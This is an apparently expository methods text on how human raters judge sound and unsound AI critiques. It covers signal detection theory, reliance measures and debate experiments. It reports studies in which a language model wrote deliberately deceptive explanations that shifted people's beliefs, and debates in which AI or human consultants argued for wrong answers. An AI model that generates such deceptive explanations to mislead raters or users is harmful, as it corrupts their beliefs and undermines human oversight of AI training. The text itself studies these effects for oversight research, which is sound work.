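Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, ran an experiment with matched true and false arguments. The 1,192 participants each judged 20 statements (23,840 observations). About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise their rating. The slider started at their first rating, so leaving it unchanged took no effort.

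The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either a verdict alone, such as "This is FALSE", or a verdict with an explanation. About half the feedback was deceptive, labeling a true statement false or a false one true.

The language model GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. After a professional fact-checker instructed them, the researchers each independently checked whether every explanation was true and whether the verdict followed from it (logical validity). They settled disagreements by discussion. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation, and the researchers built a similar set for 28 trivia statements. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

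That is weaker evidence of matching than it seems, because with 28 explanations of each kind, such a test reliably detects only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. Smaller differences may matter. On true headlines, each extra word in a deceptive explanation was associated with a rating 0.03 points higher, so ten extra words would correspond to a difference of 0.3 points.

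Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did. For true headlines, ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points in either direction after a deceptive explanation and 0.54 after an honest one. For false headlines, the averages were 0.68 and 0.39. A table in the paper labels these two groups as news and trivia, but the numbers of observations match true and false headlines. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

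Logically invalid deceptive explanations were less convincing than valid ones for false headlines (p = 0.02), with no clear difference for true headlines (p = 0.13). However, the result for false headlines is based on just four valid and seven invalid explanations. Each explanation concerned a different headline, so some of the difference may come from the headlines.

The main difficulty in interpreting the experiment is that the system's verdict changed together with the explanation. Every deceptive explanation came with a wrong verdict and every honest one with a right verdict. The people who saw only verdicts make it possible to estimate how much the explanations added. These are average final ratings of headlines, calculated from the published regression:

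| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, AI says true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, AI says false | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headline, AI says false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, AI says true | 2.39 | 2.64 |

A wrong verdict without an explanation lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.71, compared with a right verdict. Adding an explanation to the wrong verdict moved ratings by only another 0.25 points in each case. The figures of 0.72 and 0.32 quoted in the paper are interaction terms, which measure differences between effects. For trivia, deceptive explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the verdict.

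The changing verdict also affects the comparison between honest and deceptive explanations. The published averages imply that people's first ratings averaged about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. Somebody at 2.0 can move down by only 1 point after an honest "FALSE" but up by 3 points after a deceptive "TRUE". Dividing each average change by the distance available gives a fairer comparison:

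| | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI says false | 39% | 41% |
| AI says true | 31% | 22% |

On this measure, deceptive explanations were no more persuasive than honest ones that argued for the same verdict. The calculation is rough because it uses averages and compares true headlines with false ones. The experiment shows that false explanations can make people's beliefs less accurate, but not that falsehood itself makes an explanation more convincing.

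Honest explanations weren't always sound either. The researchers labelled 14 of the 28 honest explanations of headlines logically invalid. One rejected the claim that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize because Barack Obama had won it in 2009. The verdict is right and the fact about Obama is true, but Fauci could have won in another year. An honest explanation in the trivia set rejected the claim that the radius is a leg bone but misidentified the bone in the lower leg as the femur, which is the thigh bone.

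Matched pairs avoid this problem because both critiques argue for the same verdict. If raters switch to Answer B more often after the critique about the empty list than after the one about negative numbers, the verdict can't explain the difference.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues later published the results for headlines at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). That version covers 589 people and 11,780 observations.

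### What mislabelling does to the results

Labels can be wrong even when several people check them. A figure in the 2024 paper marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true, while the full list of statements correctly marks it as false. The figure and the list also differ on which explanation is honest.

Suppose that raters change their rating after 60% of sound critiques and 20% of unsound ones, a gap of 0.40. Now suppose that 10% of the critiques labelled sound are really unsound, and 10% of those labelled unsound are really sound. The experimenter will observe:

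- hit rate: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56
- false-alarm rate: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24

The gap has shrunk to 0.32. In general, if a share e of each class is mislabelled,

observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

At e = 0.25 the measured gap is half the true gap, and at e = 0.5 it is zero. If the two classes have different shares of wrong labels, a and b, the multiplier becomes 1 − a − b. For example, if 5% of the sound class and 25% of the unsound class are mislabelled, a true gap of 0.40 would be measured as 0.28. Judging by the agreement figures from Kim and colleagues, "unsound" labels are probably the less reliable ones.

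An experimenter who can estimate the labeling error rate e, for example by having a stricter panel recheck a random sample, can correct the observed gap by dividing it by 1 − 2e. This also widens the margin of error. With e = 0.1, detecting the smaller observed gap takes about 1.56 times as many ratings as detecting the full gap with perfect labels.

The formula assumes that raters respond to a mislabelled critique as they do to others of its true class. But an unsound critique that experts mistake for a sound one will probably persuade raters too. Suppose 10 of 100 unsound critiques are so plausible that experts label them sound and raters change their ratings in response 60% of the time. If the overall false-alarm rate is still 20%, the rate for the other 90 must be about 16%. Moving the 10 plausible critiques into the sound class leaves the hit rate at 60%, so the gap between the hit rate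 and the false-alarm rate rises from 40 to about 44 points. Mislabelling can make raters look more discerning than they are. Dropping the items experts disagree on won't prevent this when every expert makes the same mistake.

### Critiques about taste and values

No test can confirm the critique that Answer A's line-by-line explanation is clutter. Whether that critique can have a gold label depends on the role raters are meant to play. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In the extension role, raters apply the developers' judgments to cases the developers have no time to consider. In the evidence role, raters supply information about something else, such as a fact or a community's views. In the authority role, a representative group of raters helps decide how the system should behave, and its decisions count because of whom it represents.

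| Raters' role | What makes a critique sound | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developers would accept it | The developers' verdict |
| Evidence about facts | It is true and important to the task | A test or expert judgment |
| Evidence about preferences | The relevant community agrees with it | None, but a survey can estimate the share who agree |
| Authority | The raters themselves decide | None |

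Coyne gives InstructGPT as an example of extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If a company wants short explanations, the critique that calls A's explanation clutter can be sound by that standard. If raters are there to represent beginners, and a survey found that 35% of beginners agreed with the critique, labelling it simply "unsound" would discard their views. If raters have authority, an experimenter can report how far their ratings moved but has no basis for calling a change a mistake.

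Coyne advises developers to divide annotation into separate dimensions and choose the appropriate role for raters in each. A single critique can be divided in the same way. "The explanation spends 300 words on six lines of code, which is too many" combines a word count with a matter of taste. If the explanation has only 90 words, the critique is unsound whatever role the raters have. An experimenter can therefore measure how often raters accept false factual claims even when the overall preference has no right answer.

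Instructions to raters also need to use the same standard as the labels that mark critiques as sound or unsound. If raters are told to give their own preference but the analyst scores them against the developers' style guide, some will look stubborn or gullible for following the instructions. Coyne warns that when instructions are vague, some annotators try to follow company policy while others apply their own standards.

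### Debriefing raters

Researchers should tell raters which of the critiques they read were deliberately false. At the end of their experiment, Danry and colleagues told participants that all the feedback came from an AI system and that some of it "was simply deceptive". The quoted message didn't identify the deceptive items. Each participant had seen about ten, and those who judged headlines had read false claims about real politicians and, in some cases, vaccines. A general warning could leave participants believing some of these claims or doubting explanations that were true.

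An item-by-item debriefing is safer. It should give the correct fact first, because repeated exposure to a false claim makes people more likely to believe it, as Danry and colleagues note in the 2025 version. For the weather program, it could read: "The function starts from the first reading, so it handles negative temperatures correctly. The critique you read was wrong about this." A short question afterwards would show whether the rater has understood.

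The debriefing has to wait until after the rater's last rating, so that it doesn't affect their trust in later critiques. If the final rating comes a day after the critique, the rater stays misinformed overnight. That may be acceptable for a point about Python but not for medical advice. Raters who quit early also need the correction, which the experimenter can send through the recruitment site.

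Experimenters can reduce the deception by telling raters at the start that some critiques will be wrong. This warning may make raters more suspicious of every critique, so the results might not apply to raters who weren't warned.

Professional raters who believe a false critique of code could also repeat its error in their paid work. The experimenter should tell them what was wrong with the critique before they return to that work, and keep any ratings they gave after deliberately false critiques out of reward model training data.

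## Separating discernment from willingness to change

With a set of critiques labelled sound or unsound, an experimenter can compute each rater's hit rate (how often they change their rating after a sound critique) and false-alarm rate (how often they change it after an unsound one). But the two rates don't always show which rater is better. Suppose one rater changes their rating after 80% of sound critiques and 60% of unsound ones, while another changes after 50% and 20%. The first rater may be worse at judging critiques, or may just be more willing to change their ratings. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, estimates discernment and willingness to change separately.

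### A threshold for being convinced

The theory treats sound critiques as the signal, unsound critiques as the noise, and changing the rating as the response. It assumes that each critique seems convincing to the rater to some degree, and that the rater changes the rating whenever that degree passes a threshold. Sound critiques seem more convincing on average, but some unsound critiques seem more convincing than some sound ones.

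In the standard version, the impressions from each kind of critique follow a normal distribution, and both curves have the same spread. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. If the midpoint is zero, the curve for sound critiques is centred at d'/2 and the curve for unsound ones at −d'/2. The hit rate is the share of the sound curve above c, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the unsound curve above c.

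The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.20) = −0.84. The two rates then give

z(hit rate) = d'/2 − c

z(false-alarm rate) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d', and adding them gives −2c:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
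|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager rater | 80% | 60% | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 | −½ × (0.84 + 0.25) = −0.55 |
| Cautious rater | 50% | 20% | 0 + 0.84 = 0.84 | −½ × (0 − 0.84) = 0.42 |

A d' of zero means the rater changes their rating equally often after sound and unsound critiques. A positive c means reluctance to change, and a negative c means readiness. The eager rater accepts far more sound critiques than the cautious rater but distinguishes them less well from unsound ones. With the cautious rater's threshold of 0.42, the eager rater would accept about 45% of sound critiques and 24% of unsound ones, and both rates are worse than the cautious rater's.

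For the four ways of presenting AI advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment on used-car prices, the published rates imply that c fell from −0.31 to −0.56 between the plainest presentation and the most detailed, while d' only rose from 0.31 to 0.38. (Nobody recorded a first answer, so the rates include cases in which people would have agreed with the AI anyway.)

### Estimates from a few critiques

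A rater who changes after all 10 sound critiques has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy adjusts both rates slightly:

adjusted rate = (changes + 0.5) / (critiques + 1)

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people told AI teammates from human ones, and leaves "Not sure" answers out of the calculation. An annotation study that offers "cannot tell" also needs a rule, set in advance, for whether moving from A to "cannot tell" counts as a change.

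With the correction, a rater who changes after 10 of 10 sound critiques and 2 of 10 unsound ones has a d' of 2.44. A rater with the same percentages on 50 critiques of each kind has a d' of 3.15, so raters who read different numbers of critiques aren't directly comparable. Unequal numbers of sound and unsound critiques are a bigger problem. A rater who changes after every one of 45 sound and 5 unsound critiques shows no discernment, but the adjusted rates are 0.989 and 0.917, which gives a d' of 0.91. Using equal numbers of each kind avoids this.

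Even without extreme rates, d' is very imprecise for a single rater. If the cautious rater read 20 critiques of each kind, the standard error of d' would be about 0.42, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 1.7. For an 80% chance of detecting that the cautious rater has a higher d' than the eager one, each would have to read nearly 900 sound critiques and 900 unsound ones. About 15 of each would be enough to detect that they differ in c, because they are much further apart in c and its standard error is always half that of d'.

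This imbalance matters when a study reports a change in c but none in d'. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People who saw an AI's recommendation had a lower threshold for saying the theme was present than people without AI, by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design. Neither d' nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d' but were just as prone to the shift in c. The shift is well supported, but each person judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in d'.

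A hierarchical model makes better use of short sessions by estimating all the raters together. It predicts each single response:

probability of a change = Φ(d' × x − c)

Here Φ is the inverse of z, and x is ½ for a sound critique and −½ for an unsound one. Each rater has their own d' and c, which vary around a group average in the model. The model pulls a rater's estimates towards that average, more strongly when the rater has read few critiques. Each critique should also have its own adjustment, because some unsound critiques fool almost everyone. The model can't correct wrong labels, so mislabelled critiques distort d' just as they distort the gap between the two rates.

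Averaging the rates across raters before calculating d' can underestimate their discernment. For example, two raters might both have a d' of 1, but one is very willing to change (c = −1) and the other is very reluctant (c = 1). The first has a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 69%, while the second has rates of 31% and 7%. The averages are 62% and 38%, which give a d' of only 0.62.

Short sessions can't reliably rank raters. In the used-car experiment, each of the 240 participants judged 16 listings, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, close to the roughly 12 points that chance alone would produce. In the mixed model, accuracy varied a great deal between cars but hardly at all between people.

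### Curves from confidence ratings

The formulas for d' and c assume that impressions of sound and unsound critiques have the same spread, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test that assumption. Impressions of sound critiques might vary more, for example because some critiques describe an obvious crash and others a subtle error in a loop.

Confidence ratings provide several pairs of rates from the same responses. Suppose a rater reports their confidence in the answer they chose before and after reading 100 sound and 100 unsound critiques. The experimenter can count only large drops as changes, then include smaller ones. Here are some invented counts:

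| What counts as a change | After sound critiques | After unsound critiques | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drop of 40 points or more | 37 | 7 | 1.14 |
| A drop of 20 points or more | 63 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Any drop | 84 | 69 | 0.50 |

The rater's judgments are the same in every row, but d' more than halves as the definition of a change loosens. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each row traces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the rater's impressions of sound and unsound critiques had equal spreads, plotting the z values of these rates would give a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope here is about 0.67, which implies that the spread is 1.5 times as large for sound critiques as for unsound ones.

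The area under the ROC curve is a safer summary in this case because it doesn't require bell-curve distributions. It's the probability that a randomly chosen sound critique lowers the rater's confidence more than a randomly chosen unsound one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and joining the points above with straight lines gives about 0.70.

The eager and cautious raters may discern equally well after all and differ only in their thresholds. This would be true if impressions of sound critiques varied 1.3 times as much as impressions of unsound ones, because both raters would then lie on the same ROC curve. Binary choices alone can't rule out this difference in variability.

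### Ten datasets of AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* applies signal detection theory to ten datasets, which contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks include diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders will be rearrested. People received an AI's verdict, in some cases with its confidence or a probability, but without the reasons a critique would give.

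The AI was right 77% of the time. The hit rate is the 34% adoption of correct advice reported earlier, and since people kept 80% of their right answers against wrong advice, the false-alarm rate is 20%. The implied values are

d' = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −½ × (−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

People were therefore poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to follow either. These two values are only illustrative because the rates are pooled across datasets and people.

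Some of the rates also measure something other than a response to advice. In the colonoscopy data, doctors gave their second diagnosis at least two weeks after their first, so ordinary drift accounts for some of the changes. In the news data, the AI answered "unsure" for about 65% of the true headlines, and the analysis treats "unsure" as wrong advice. A reader who still believes a true headline after seeing "unsure" is then counted as resisting a false claim, even though "unsure" is hardly a claim that the headline is false. For four of the ten datasets, the rates are only the group-based estimates described earlier.

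Some of the original experiments also tested AI advice with explanations, which are closer to critiques. The analysis found no clear pattern in d' or c with explanations, although they might be expected to raise d' and lower c.

### Sensing one's own mistake

When raters choose between two answers and then read a critique that opposes their choice, the critique supports the right answer only if they chose the wrong one. The hit rate, or how often raters switch to the right answer, is therefore measured only on raters who were initially wrong, and the false-alarm rate, or how often they switch to the wrong answer, only on those who were initially right. If people who are wrong tend to feel less sure, they may switch more often without judging the argument at all.

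Suppose raters ignore what critiques say. When a critique opposes them, they switch 60% of the time if they were unsure and 10% of the time if they were confident:

| | Share who were unsure | Share who were confident | Overall switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who were wrong | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% |
| Raters who were right | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% |

These rates give a d' of 0.42, almost the same as in the ten datasets, although nobody in this example evaluated a critique. The people in the real datasets may well have judged the advice on its merits, but we can't tell this from their d'.

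Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment suggests that the problem is real. When the AI consultant opposed the judges, they switched answers 74.7% of the time if it was right and 50.7% if it was wrong, which implies a d' of 0.65. When the consultant agreed with them, judges who were wrong switched 18.9% of the time and those who were right switched 10.4%, which would give a d' of 0.38 even though they saw no opposing argument. Some of that 0.38 may have arisen because the consultant's case for a wrong answer looked weak, not because judges sensed their own mistake.

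With a re-rating control, experimenters can compute a d' for the spontaneous changes of wrong and right raters and subtract it from the d' after critiques. This corrects for drift but not for unsure raters who would give way to any opposition. To measure that tendency, experimenters can add a second control in which raters see a verdict without an argument, such as "another reviewer preferred B". Jones and colleagues included a similar condition in their third experiment. Their rates imply a d' of 0.93 after conversations and −0.21 after answers alone, though their evidence that true positions persuade better is mixed overall.

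Recording confidence before the critique also lets the analyst compare wrong and right raters who felt equally sure. In the invented example, unsure raters switch 60% of the time and confident raters 10%, whether they were wrong or right, so d' is zero within each group. The comparison depends on how precisely the scale measures confidence. If raters use "70%" for a wide range of feelings, those who were wrong may still have been less sure than those who were right, even though both gave the same number.

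The most direct solution is to write unsound critiques of wrong answers. In the weather example, raters who wrongly prefer A can read either the true critique about the empty list or the false one about negative temperatures. All of them are wrong, and both critiques favour B, so only the quality of the argument differs. A study can add raters who chose the right answer and read a false critique of it. With invented results:

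| | Switch after critique |
|---|---|
| Wrong raters, sound critique | 70% |
| Wrong raters, unsound critique | 45% |
| Right raters, unsound critique | 25% |

The usual comparison, between the top and bottom rows, gives a d' of 1.20. Comparing the two groups of raters who were wrong gives 0.65, which measures how well they judge the argument. The remaining 0.55 comes from the difference between raters who were wrong and raters who were right. Raters who were wrong may have sensed their mistake, or unsound critiques may have been easier to refute when aimed at a good answer.

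### Relative reliance

Research on AI advice has its own names for these rates. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures based on people's answers before and after advice:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which people adopt correct advice after first answering wrongly.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which people keep a correct answer after receiving wrong advice.

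In a choice between two answers, RAIR is the hit rate and RSR is one minus the false-alarm rate. Both measures leave out cases in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. This is better than counting every wrong answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, since some people would have made the same mistake without the advice. But RAIR is calculated only from people whose first answer was wrong, and RSR only from people whose first answer was right, so they have the same weakness as d'.

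Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people, who each classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was wrong by design. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | RAIR | RSR | Implied d' | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 0.23 | 0.40 |

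In the verdict-only group, people adopted advice about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they kept most of their answers whatever the AI said. The implied d' is close to zero, which suggests that they could barely tell right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

They also argued that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would have caused a significant fall in RSR. A change in c alone that was large enough to explain the rise in RAIR would have lowered RSR by about 9 points. RSR fell by 2.4 points, but the published test result implies a 95% interval from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 5. The highlighting may have improved discernment, but the data can't rule out a change in willingness alone.

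RSR alone can be even more misleading. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with the help of two AI tools. One tool was trained on balanced data and the other on data with far too many cases of dengue fever. Half of each tool's advice was wrong. People resisted wrong advice more often with the biased tool (RSR was 75%, compared with 58% for the balanced one), but they also adopted right advice far less often (RAIR was 12%, compared with 55%). Treating these averages as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d' of −0.50 for the biased tool and 0.33 for the balanced one. The negative value means that people using the biased tool gave up right answers after wrong advice more often than they adopted right advice. Both d' values are rough because the formulas assume two options, and there were three diseases to choose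 from.

Reporting both measures usually reveals a change in willingness. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that highlighted features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A lower criterion would produce this pattern. However, many experiments don't report both measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, and sixteen reported accuracy, which can't distinguish better discernment from a more suitable threshold.

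### Measuring the cost of each weakness

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance by the loss in performance it causes. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the likelier one. The baseline is either always keeping the person's answer or always taking the AI's, whichever performs better. The difference in performance between the ideal and the baseline is the most that good judgment could add.

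Suppose a critic disagrees with a rater on 100 pairs. The critic has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them and a 30% chance on the other 50. Always switching gives an average of 60 right answers and never switching gives 40, so the baseline is the higher score, 60. The ideal decision-maker switches only on the 90% pairs and averages 80. A real rater who switches on 40 of the 90% pairs and 20 of the others averages 64.

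Guo and colleagues then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to switch as often as the rater. With the 60 switches in this example, it would get 76 answers right. The drop of 4 from 80 to 76 is the reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too rarely. The drop of 12 from 76 to 64 is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong pairs. The losses are 20% and 60% of the 20 answers at stake.

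They applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But almost all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, not from following it too often, so teaching people to be more sceptical in general would have achieved little.

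Reliance loss roughly corresponds to a badly placed criterion, and discrimination loss to a low d', but this correspondence fails at the extremes. In the example with 100 pairs, a rater might be unable to tell strong critiques from weak ones and know only that the critic is right 60% of the time. This rater does best by switching every time, which gives 60 right answers. An ideal decision-maker forced to switch every time also gets 60. The discrimination loss is therefore zero and the reliance loss is 100%, even though the rater's only problem is that they can't discriminate.

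This may explain an odd result in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of a study on fake hotel reviews. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words. The accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it can't directly help people decide which verdicts to trust. But it made people follow the AI more often, and discrimination loss tends to shrink as people get closer to always following it.

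The ideal decision-maker is also hard to estimate when every case is a different text, because no case occurs often enough to show how likely each answer is to be right. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the observed outcomes as if they were known in advance, which overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could do. They reached similar conclusions after grouping similar cases.

### How reluctant a rater should be

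No value of c is best in every setting. If most opposing critiques are sound, a rater should change readily, and if most are unsound, a rater should demand more. The costs matter too, since giving up a right rating may do more or less harm than keeping a wrong one. In the equal-spread model, the best criterion is

best c = ln[(share unsound × cost of a false alarm) / (share sound × cost of a miss)] / d'

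where ln is the natural logarithm and a miss is a failure to change after a sound critique. For a rater with a d' of 1:

| Share unsound | Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Equal | −1.39 | 97% | 81% |
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 80% | Equal | 1.39 | 19% | 3% |
| 50% | Twice as high | 0.69 | 42% | 12% |
| 20% | Four times as high | 0 | 69% | 31% |

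When four in five critiques are sound and both kinds of error are equally bad, this rater makes the fewest mistakes with a false-alarm rate of 81%, so such a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of gullibility. For the same reason, the more discerning rater isn't always more useful. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the eager rater from the start of the section makes fewer mistakes than the cautious one whenever more than about 57% of critiques are sound. At 80% sound, the eager rater responds correctly 72% of the time and the cautious one 56%.

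The relevant figure is the proportion of critiques opposing the rater that are unsound, which can differ greatly from the critic's overall error rate. In the book-review data from *Beyond AI advice*, people working alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. If the AI's errors were independent of people's, it would be wrong in 58% of its disagreements with them. For the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so under the same assumption the AI would be wrong in only about 13% of disagreements. Although the two AIs were almost equally accurate, readers had good reason to resist the AI's advice on book reviews but very little on hotel reviews.

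Across all ten datasets, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the first group and 20% of the second, so advice raised accuracy by about 0.21 × 34 − 0.13 × 20 = 4.5 percentage points. With a d' of 0.43 and both kinds of error weighted equally, the best c would have been −1.12 instead of 0.63, and the gain would have been about 8.5 points. Following the AI every time would have gained 8 points, so when discernment is this weak, even the best threshold is barely better than automatic acceptance. Raising d' to 1 and adjusting the threshold to match would increase the gain to about 11 points.

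The assumption that false alarms and misses do equal harm is doubtful for preference ratings. If a single AI critic wrongly objects to line-by-line explanations in thousands of answers, raters who believe it will all make the same mistake, and the reward model will learn to penalise such explanations. Mistakes that raters make independently are more likely to cancel out. This is a reason to treat false alarms as more harmful than misses. If they are four times as harmful, the best threshold is neutral even when 80% of the critic's objections are right. But raters also share blind spots, such as errors in confidently worded answers, and when they miss a sound critique, those errors stay in the data. An annotation team would have to train reward models on both kinds of mistake to find out which does more harm.

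## Adding a reply to the critique

A rater who reads only a critique may accept a false claim in it because nobody has pointed out what is wrong. A rebuttal can point out such errors. If the rater still rejects Answer A after reading the best available defence of it, the change in rating is more likely to be warranted than one measured straight after the critique.

### Three ratings

The procedure adds a step to the pre-post design. The rater gives a pre-rating, rates again after reading the critique, and rates a third time after reading the rebuttal. Most raters who start out preferring A will hold (prefer A all three times), move and stay (switch to B after the critique and keep that answer), or move and return (switch to B after the critique, then back to A after the rebuttal). A few may switch only after the rebuttal, perhaps because a weak defence suggests that no better one exists.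 The analyst should count these raters separately.

Suppose 100 raters prefer the original weather-station program, which crashes on an empty list. They read the sound critique that points out the crash, then this rebuttal: "A Python loop over an empty list runs zero times, so a day without readings can't cause an error." The claim about loops is true, which makes the rebuttal persuasive, but the program crashes one line before the loop, when it tries to get the first reading from the list.

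Another 100 raters prefer the clean version of A, which checks for an empty list and is better than B. They read the false critique about negative temperatures. The rebuttal uses the earlier example of a day with readings of −5 and −9, which raters can check by following the code.

Here are some invented results:

| | Sound critique, misleading rebuttal | Unsound critique, good rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
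| Held | 30 | 60 |
| Moved and stayed | 45 | 8 |
| Moved and returned | 25 | 32 |

After the critiques, 110 raters had switched to B, and 70 of them (64%) were right to. After the rebuttals, 53 still preferred B, and 45 of them (85%) were right. A switch that lasted through the rebuttal is better evidence for B because 45 of the 70 warranted switches (64%) lasted, compared with only 8 of the 40 unwarranted ones (20%). If the rebuttals had reversed the same share of both, a switch that lasted would be no better evidence than one recorded right after the critique.

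The rebuttals reversed 32 unwarranted changes, but they also reversed 25 warranted ones, so the number of correct ratings rose only from 130 to 137 out of 200. If more than about 56% of the critiques had been sound, the same rebuttals would have made the ratings less accurate.

Some raters would return to A even without a rebuttal, so a control group should give the third rating without seeing one. If 25 of the 70 raters who moved to B after the sound critique return to A after the misleading rebuttal, but 10 would have returned anyway, the rebuttal accounts for about 15 of the returns. Another group should skip the middle rating, because raters who have just chosen B may feel they have to defend it.

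On a five-point scale, raters can also move partway back to their first rating. Someone who moves from "A slightly better" to "B much better" and then back to "B slightly better" has updates of +3 and +2 from the first rating, so two-thirds of the change remains.

### Short debates

Several experiments have presented human judges with opposing arguments, mostly about questions on science-fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had writers argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with quotations from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story, typically about 5,000 words long. They were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and least accurate with the story alone.

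Many of these workers may hardly have read the arguments. Their median time was 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without, although the two arguments could total 1,000 characters. Parrish and colleagues suggested another reason for the result. Each writer had argued independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the other side's case.

They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), which comes close to the last two steps of the three-rating design. Professional writers added a counter-argument to each argument. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, answered after reading the arguments and again after reading the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes each time. They could also abstain, and partway through the study the researchers changed the scoring to reward abstaining more. These are the shares of correct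 answers:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, weak incentive to abstain | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Quotations only, weak incentive | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Arguments, strong incentive to abstain | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Quotations only, strong incentive | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The third row shows why a comparison group matters. The share of correct answers rose by 4.1 points after the counter-arguments, but it also rose by 3.4 points when judges saw no arguments. Both increases came mostly from judges abstaining less the second time.

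The study had so few judges that it could have missed a modest benefit. The totals also don't show how many judges changed their answers, so the published results of an experiment with three ratings should include the number of raters who followed each pattern.

### Debates about stories the judge can't read

Longer debates gave better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges saw only the arguments and the short quotations from the story that debaters chose to reveal. After each round, they gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, which slightly lowered their score.

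Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer won 40% of the time. Debate's 10-point advantage is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. The researchers also introduced consultancy months after the debates began, and the set of debaters changed over that time.

When GPT-4 argued, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so an opponent had little to expose. This suggests that rebuttals matter most when the critic is skilled enough to mislead.

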